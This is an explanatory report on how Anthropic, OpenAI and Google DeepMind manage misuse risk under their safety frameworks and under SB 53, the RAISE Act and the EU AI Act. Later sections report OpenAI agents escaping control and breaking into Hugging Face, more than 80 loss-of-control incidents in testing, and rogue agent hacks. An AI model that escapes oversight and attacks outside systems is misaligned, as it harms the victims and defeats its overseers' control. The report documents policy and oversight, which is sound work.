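The 2025 policy was much stricter. At the closest equivalent threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI development, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, meant to prevent theft by state-level attackers, and expected that it might need an even higher standard. Anthropic has now announced the kind of acceleration the old rule was written for, but the rule is no longer in force. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the 2026 rewrite as a whole broke promises that many people had relied on.

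Anthropic's finding is about future models, so it doesn't show that any current model needs SL4. But Anthropic deliberately wrote the threshold to include expected progress, and strong security takes a long time to build. For the finding to work as an early warning, Anthropic needs to have the stronger security in place before those models exist. Outsiders can't judge whether it will because, as Zinner notes, Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

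Some evidence suggests that Anthropic will accept delays to improve security even without a fixed security level to meet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company postponed training a new base model while it strengthened its protection against theft. A delay is most useful before training, because there are no weights to steal yet.

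At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause reduces the risk of misuse through Anthropic's products but does less to prevent theft. If Anthropic keeps training and using such models internally, thieves can still try to steal them.

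### When a company gives the weights away

Some developers publish a model's weights. Researchers can then study the model closely, and businesses can run it on their own computers without sending private data to anyone. But publishing the weights also gives attackers the same access they would get by stealing them.

Under its framework, Google may set aside the recommended security level and publish the weights of even a model at a CCL if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Google doesn't say how it would weigh them. Publication still counts as an external release, so Google must also write a safety case and judge the remaining risk of misuse acceptable. That should be very difficult for a dangerous model, because Google could no longer monitor its users, ban them or update its safeguards. It would be easier if a rival had already published a similar model, since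 Google may take other available models into account.

OpenAI's framework has no separate test for open release. A High model would have to meet the usual requirement for safeguards against misuse, but most of the methods OpenAI relies on stop working once anyone can download the model. Anthropic likewise warned in its 2025 policy that a model might be unable to pass the required attack tests once its weights are released, because users can easily retrain it to remove the safeguards.

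A company that wants to publish a model's weights therefore has to show that the model isn't dangerous even after hostile retraining. OpenAI tried to do this in August 2025, before it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Its staff acted as a well-resourced attacker and retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology tasks, with access to the web, and separately at hacking exercises. They then ran OpenAI's usual tests for dangerous abilities.

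Neither effort brought the model to High. The retrained versions did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was also below High and was available only through the company's products. gpt-oss scored slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests but did not greatly extend what people could already do with downloadable models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results before the release.

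This was a much better test than checking whether the original model refused dangerous questions, because refusals are the first thing an attacker would remove. The test's main limit is that OpenAI could only use the training methods and tools of 2025. OpenAI can retest a model on its own servers when better methods appear, and add safeguards if the results are worse. But people who downloaded gpt-oss can keep improving their copies, and OpenAI cannot withdraw them.

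## How each company decides that the remaining risk is acceptable

Safeguards reduce the risk of misuse but never remove it, so each company has to decide how much risk to accept. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different tests, and none sets a numerical limit. All three also let the company take its competitors into account. Anthropic made competition central to its February 2026 policy rewrite and dropped its promise to pause whenever it couldn't keep risks low enough, though it still paused some releases nine months later.

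### Three tests without a number

OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group reads the Safeguards Report and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose changes that would be enough, such as a smaller release. The word "sufficiently" means that OpenAI does not have to reduce the risk as far as possible, and OpenAI itself decides how much reduction is sufficient.

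Google DeepMind must reduce the residual risk to an "acceptable level" before it releases a model externally. For a model at a CCL, staff must also write a safety case arguing that the risk is that low. This makes the reasoning easier to check but doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Two reviewers could accept a safety case's estimate that the chance of a mass-casualty attack is one in 10,000 a year and still disagree about whether that is low enough to release the model.

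In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and that it speeds up medical research enough to save 500 lives a year. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, so the benefits are fifty times the expected harm. Under OpenAI's test, which doesn't mention benefits, the question is whether a one in 1,000 chance of the attack is low enough.

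Counting benefits makes sense, because withholding a useful model also does harm. But the company that estimates the benefits also earns money from them, while the people who would die in an attack may never have used the model. Anthropic's policy doesn't state what happens if a report concludes that the benefits do not justify the risks. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so it may release a model before publishing its reasons for accepting the risk.

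### Who decides, who advises and who can overrule

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Not named | Staff experts and reviewers, usually with outside feedback |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | "The appropriate governance function" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can overrule or block | Board | Not named | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |

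OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions, but this protects the public only if directors learn of a problem in time. After a release such as Astra's in September 2026, the board could still withdraw the model but couldn't undo an attack a user had already carried out.

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in its methods and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who help choose the board. The policy doesn't ordinarily give the directors or trustees a vote, but they also receive the internal criticism, so they can see whether the two decision-makers overrode their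 own experts.

GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level. This would take little effort and would involve people who do not run the business day to day, but the decision would still not be independent, because directors also have a duty to the company.

### How competitors enter the decision

A company may choose different safeguards if it considers marginal risk, which is the extra danger from one more model. Suppose a company plans to release a model that could help a novice produce a known toxin, and anyone can already download a rival model that gives the same help. Strict classifiers on the new model would hinder legitimate researchers and stop very few attackers. The company could reasonably decide that the classifiers aren't worth it, even though the total risk is high.

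OpenAI's clause applies when a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only after concluding that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim.

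Google routinely considers competitors' models when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If similar models with weaker safeguards are already available, its staff may count that as a reason to accept more risk from Google's own model. They can do this without waiting for a particular event, so outsiders find it harder to see when a competitor has affected the decision.

Anthropic has to take more steps the more it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it has to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in the Risk Report. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust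 must both approve the report.

OpenAI's clause therefore has the strictest conditions for lowering safeguards, while Anthropic's gives more people the power to refuse. The weak point in Anthropic's version is that it requires a vote only when the argument about marginal risk plays a "major" role, and it doesn't name anyone to decide whether it did. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve ordinary reports, could avoid the vote by describing marginal risk as one supporting reason among several. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk competitors have already created. If the company keeps that promise, the board and trust should at least be able to see that they ought to have had a vote.

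### How small increases add up

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance each year of a mass-casualty biological attack, and five developers then release new models one after another. Each developer compares the risk with its model to the risk just before its release, and accepts an increase of up to half a percentage point.

| Developer | Risk before release | Increase it measures | Risk after release | Total increase since the start |
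|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 0.5 points | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| B | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| C | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| D | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
| E | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 3.5% | 2.5 points |

Every developer kept to its limit, yet the total risk rose from 1% to 3.5%. If the five had agreed never to let the total rise more than one percentage point above the original 1%, developer C would have had to improve its safeguards or wait. Without such an agreement, A can now measure its next model against a risk of 3.5%, and the total can rise again in the same way.

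In practice, the increases would not simply add up. An attacker needs only one model and will probably choose the one with the weakest safeguards, so a single careless developer could account for most of the total. The other four would then make little difference by tightening their own safeguards. This is the best argument for considering marginal risk, but it also gives them a reason to do nothing until the careless developer improves.

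Open-weight models show how the baseline rises in practice. OpenAI found that gpt-oss added little to existing downloadable models, which was a reasonable argument for that one release, but gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer. The rise is permanent because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

The baseline can rise quickly. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and held them back from general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. The developer of the GLM models usually publishes their weights, so by autumn many more people may have had access to an ability that Anthropic had given only to selected cyberdefenders in the spring.

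OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" than a rival would require little of it in a case like this. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or ban the people who download it, so almost any classifier would make OpenAI more protective. Nearly all the constraint on OpenAI would come from its other main condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk. That condition could still justify keeping strong safeguards. Many people who could misuse a chatbot don't have the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves, and a model that is good at hacking may be much less useful for making biological weapons.

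### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Before the rewrite, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. If it reached a new level of capability without the safeguards for that level, it had to pause development and deployment.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which GovAI traces through the earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The exception in the second version was much broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

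In February 2026 Anthropic removed the general promise to pause, explaining that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

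The table compares the two versions.

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless the exception applies | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards at the threshold for known weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3, kept as a promise regardless of competitors |
| Security against state-level thieves | ASL-4, promised for later thresholds but never fully defined | RAND's SL4, recommended for the whole industry |
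| Argument that dangerous models are safe enough | "Affirmative case" promised at a threshold for automating entry-level AI research | "Strong argument" recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards with little detail | A public roadmap of specific goals, which Anthropic may change |
| Public account of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports that cover overall risk and weigh it against benefits |

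The rewrite weakened Anthropic's promises about the safeguards it would add later, when models became more dangerous, but Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it was already using. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong requirements and could relax them if competitors were careless. Anthropic now starts with weaker requirements and promises to strengthen them only if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead.

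Under the old policy, an employee who wanted to release a model without the required safeguards had to show that the exception applied. Now an employee who wants to delay a release has to persuade the company that the delay is worthwhile, except in the few situations where the policy still requires one.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic lists three such situations in an appendix. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

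| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
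| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's promises to delay apply when every competitor is far behind or every serious competitor is very safe, but not when one competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic used that last situation to justify the rewrite, and it is probably the most likely one. A single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

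Anthropic also needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often have too little information. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so it would be very hard to get evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. The promises to delay also leave a gap for biological weapons, because neither would cover a model that could be far above CB-2 but unable to automate AI research.

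The promise about better safeguards is probably the most useful for preventing misuse. It doesn't depend on automated research, and it could apply to something as ordinary as a cheaper classifier. If Google published a method that halved the number of successful jailbreaks at no extra cost, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match that result.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Zvi Mowshowitz's objection that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on has some support from within Anthropic. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, says its biggest change is the move away from implied commitments to pause. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that the old policy was binding, but says it never fully was, because of the exception and because the company could always revise the text.

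GovAI worries most about how weaker promises will affect companies' behaviour. A company that has promised to pause loses public trust if it releases a dangerous model, and may attract regulators. If it does pause, it gives credible evidence that the danger is serious. A company that admits to high risk in a Risk Report but defends the release would attract much less attention. GovAI also fears that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy its weaker promises without its new reports.

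Karnofsky replies that the old rule distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop for years, since he saw no quick way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves. Staff were therefore under heavy pressure to find that the model had not crossed the threshold. He doesn't think they gave in to that pressure, but he wanted to remove it. He also argues that teams work better towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. In his view, the pressure to meet the ASL-3 standard helped produce Anthropic's strong biological classifiers, while the ASL-4 requirements were so far out of reach that they led to little useful work.

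His other argument is that a company may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince outsiders that they are dangerous. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger, and nine months later Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped at that point would look alarmist, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

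Anthropic's actions since the rewrite offer some support for his argument about distorted judgement. Under the 2025 policy, a finding like the one it made on automated AI research in November 2026 would have required at least ASL-4 security, giving the company a strong reason to avoid it. But some of that pressure may remain. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, it still used a more lenient standard of proof for CB-2 than for CB-1, even though crossing the threshold would no longer have forced it to stop.

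In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends the company's wider strategy rather than the details of its policy. He describes a "race to the top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice and market forces push others to copy it. For example, he says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He believes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. But he writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

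Amodei accepts that this strategy involves a tension, because a leading company influences others more strongly but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he sees little benefit in a strategy that encourages rivals to copy both the practices and the speed. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place. That weakens the case for refusing to promise a pause that might end Anthropic's lead.

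Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, goes further and argues that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks a pause would give more time and show China that the United States is serious about an international slowdown. He would resume development only if negotiations fail, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Karnofsky and Lifland disagree mostly about how others would react. Karnofsky expects competitors to treat one company's pause as an opportunity, while Lifland hopes a pause could lead to an agreement.

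GovAI at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively, then more positively. It considers three things Anthropic could have done once it doubted that it would ever pause alone: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. GovAI prefers the last, because using the exception would tempt the company to understate the risk it was adding. But it notes that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

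GovAI's preference is persuasive if Anthropic would not have paused. A false promise can lead employees, customers and lawmakers to think that somebody has dealt with the problem. But Anthropic could have been honest about long pauses and still promised shorter ones. For example, it could have committed to hold back any model for up to three months if its biological classifiers failed an agreed test. GovAI itself says that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

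### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several delays in one essay. The delays had different causes, though news reports sometimes treated them as one decision.

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough | When the classifiers have improved; no date |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing and stronger monitoring and controls | No date |
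| Initial training of the next frontier model | Better security for the weights and better alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

The release pause relates most directly to misuse. Anthropic pushed back some launches because, as Amodei explained, the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei did not say what the standard was, how far short the classifiers fell, or whether the problem was biological misuse, cyberattacks or both.

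An automated system that Anthropic had built earlier to attack its own biological classifiers may have helped it find the weakness. Anthropic wanted the system to match its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, a goal it met in October. A company that gets better at breaking its own classifiers should expect to find them weaker than it thought, but Anthropic has not said whether the system led it to this weakness.

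Anthropic delayed the training by at least six weeks, from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no specific incident had caused the delay, unlike an earlier pause, when Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September, before the delay, Amodei had argued that capabilities had begun to advance too quickly for risk prevention to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

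Anthropic was also under public pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, so their demands related more to the training delay than to the problem with the classifiers. The pressure could still have influenced when and how Anthropic announced all the delays.

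The cost of the pause is hard to estimate. Amodei calls the delays costly, and postponing a launch can mean losing sales. But Anthropic kept selling its existing models, and its share price rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors apparently did not expect serious damage, although other news may also have affected the price.

### Did the policy require the pause?

The public evidence suggests that Anthropic's policy did not require the delay. For known chemical and biological weapons, the policy requires classifiers at least as robust as the ones Anthropic first built in early 2025. Amodei was describing a higher standard for more capable models, and nothing in his explanation suggests that the classifiers had fallen below the 2025 minimum. CB-2 would not have required a delay either, because Anthropic promises only ASL-3-strength protections there, over a wider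 range of uses. If the problem was cyberattacks, the policy has no threshold that could have required a delay.

A clear failure to meet the minimum would have broken Anthropic's promise to maintain its protections, but GovAI points out that the policy leaves unclear whether the company would then pause.

The promises tied to competitors come closer to applying, because of Anthropic's finding on automated research earlier in November. Anthropic promises to delay when it is in the lead, and one of the two requirements for that promise may have been met if it expected to develop a highly capable model imminently. The other requirement is clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, and Anthropic has not claimed to have any. It also promises to match its competitors if they can all make a strong argument that their own models are safe, but it has not claimed that they can.

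In its policy, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer, even outside the listed situations. It added this point in April 2026 and described the change as mostly a clarification. The sentence allowed the pause but did not require it, because Anthropic could have considered pausing and decided against it without breaking its commitment.

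The pause is good evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a rule that forces it to. It also weakens the strongest version of Anthropic's argument about competition, since the company held back models on its own, without any promise from its rivals to do the same. But a delay of weeks is much easier than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared, and it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if waiting threatened its position in the market.

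A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had written in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company sometimes does the right thing at substantial sacrifice and at other times is deeply disappointing. A written rule would matter most when it disappoints. The 2025 policy barred Anthropic from releasing a model without the required safeguards unless it used the exception. Under the current policy, it can end the November pause whenever its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer are satisfied, and it has not published the standard they use for the classifiers. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time, but on 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

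## Which laws and outside reviewers hold the companies to their frameworks

California's SB 53, the first US law requiring AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union can impose much larger fines than the states can. But these laws mostly let the companies write their own rules. When California sued OpenAI over its safety practices in November 2026, it relied on older laws about business conduct and public nuisance.

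### What the laws require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty on misuse | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it | Publish a similar framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
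| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

SB 53's main duties apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework and issue a report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report must give the results of the company's risk assessments, disclose any involvement of outside evaluators, and describe the steps the company took under its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the reporting requirement.

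The law sets no capability threshold and specifies no safeguards. Each company decides how dangerous a model must be before stronger protections apply, and the state can then hold the company to that decision. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower for cyberattacks than for weapons. It covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a hacker directed the model at each step might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

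Only the state can enforce most of SB 53. The law firm Steptoe notes that the attorney general may seek fines for violations such as failing to publish a framework or report an incident, and that only whistleblowers can bring private lawsuits. A watchdog group that finds a violation can publicise it or complain to the attorney general, but can't sue the company under this law.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Among other changes listed in an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false or misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed the duty to publish risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally. The state's Office of Emergency Services still receives summaries of those assessments but keeps them confidential.

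New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. State laws may not last in their current form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the US government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. All three companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Anthropic therefore has to assess cyberattacks and manipulation for the EU, although its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for either.

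METR (2025) published a template for a company framework, based mainly on that chapter. It has sections on identifying and analysing risks, deciding which risks to accept, and estimating when future models will reach higher tiers of danger. The EU's structure gives companies less choice about what to assess than California's does, but companies still set most of the thresholds.

The EU and California laws differ far more in their fines than in the duties they impose. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million under the EU law and $1 million per violation under California's.

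### Why the companies keep separate compliance documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document alongside their voluntary framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary account of best practice. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU.

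The split is practical because the laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power and define catastrophe differently from the companies. OpenAI also says its Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's legal staff oversee changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, and the company promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

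A company also has a financial reason to keep its most demanding promises out of the legal text. Suppose one company promises in its legal framework not to release a biology-capable model until outside testers have failed to jailbreak it for 30 days, then releases it after 20. The violation is obvious. If a second company promises only "appropriate safeguards" and releases a similar model with no outside testing, the state would find it much harder to prove a violation, even though the second company was less careful.

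A company's legal compliance framework can still be broader than its voluntary one. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and has a tiered system for evaluating models' capabilities. It also covers harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments.

When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures companies can't quietly abandon their transparency practices as competition intensifies. Two months later, it openly removed the Responsible Scaling Policy's general promise to pause. That promise was about safeguards rather than transparency, but its removal shows how little SB 53 protects a promise that a company makes only in its voluntary policy.

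OpenAI's highest cyber threshold is a clear example of a promise that appears in only one of the two texts, even though both describe the ability in almost the same words.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Before release | Reduce the risk sufficiently | Do not deploy the model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
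| During development | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit promise to halt |

The closest the Frontier Governance Framework comes to requiring a halt in development is a passage saying that OpenAI "may" approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI must therefore stop work on a model whose risk is unacceptable. OpenAI could answer that it never wrote this, and that the only firm restriction is on deployment. When OpenAI kept working on Astra in August 2026, it needed a generous reading of "halt" to stay within its voluntary framework, but it probably had much less to explain under its legal one.

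### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. The group based its complaint entirely on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour when the company uses a model at that threshold internally on a large scale. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

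OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

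The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI also wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, so it had applied the threshold as a precaution. This supports OpenAI's case, because a company that risks a fine whenever it takes this precaution may become slower to take it. But OpenAI explained its narrower reading of the rule in a document released with the model, and a launch is a poor time to settle what a rule means. A legal duty to follow the framework will rarely stop a launch if the company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour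 that same day.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to choose a plan, describe it honestly and keep to it, and lets it change the plan as needed.

The same complaint would be harder to make today because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework promises safeguards "appropriate" to a model's abilities and does not specifically require protection against misalignment at the equivalent cyber tier.

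Calvin and Johnston made a second accusation in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached the Critical threshold, and Calvin asked whether OpenAI would put the safeguards required at that level in place before going further. OpenAI first confirmed a Critical rating in September, for Astra. Outsiders couldn't run the tests themselves, so they could say only that OpenAI's public account of the break-in resembled the threshold.

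### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiries

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A late amendment had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final law's main heading, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if someone dies or is injured.

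This limit matters for misuse because it also applies to stolen weights. If criminals stole a model that could help make a biological weapon, SB 53 would not clearly require a report until the theft had led to a death or injury. By then the state might have lost months it could have spent looking for the thieves. The EU's stricter code gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

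In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

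On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about how safe its testing was. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation.

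OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the Hugging Face hack, and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

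The complaint's first page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. Neither law depends on an AI framework. In the introduction, Bonta does accuse OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies", but he doesn't identify them there and mentions them mainly to support the claim that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

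A company could still face a lawsuit for breaking a public promise in its voluntary framework, even if it left that promise out of its compliance document. Nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in itself was not misuse. But Bonta objects that OpenAI omits or removes protections while testing and training models, a stage that most of the companies' misuse rules don't cover either.

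The possible penalties are hard to predict. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it did so for each of a million misled users. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and is asking the court to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could affect OpenAI's safety practices much more than a fine under SB 53.

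The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking a framework. It is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so a framework could become evidence if the agency decided that a company had falsely described its safeguards.

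### Who checks the companies from outside

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. A reviewer must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in the company. The people doing the review, and their managers, must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

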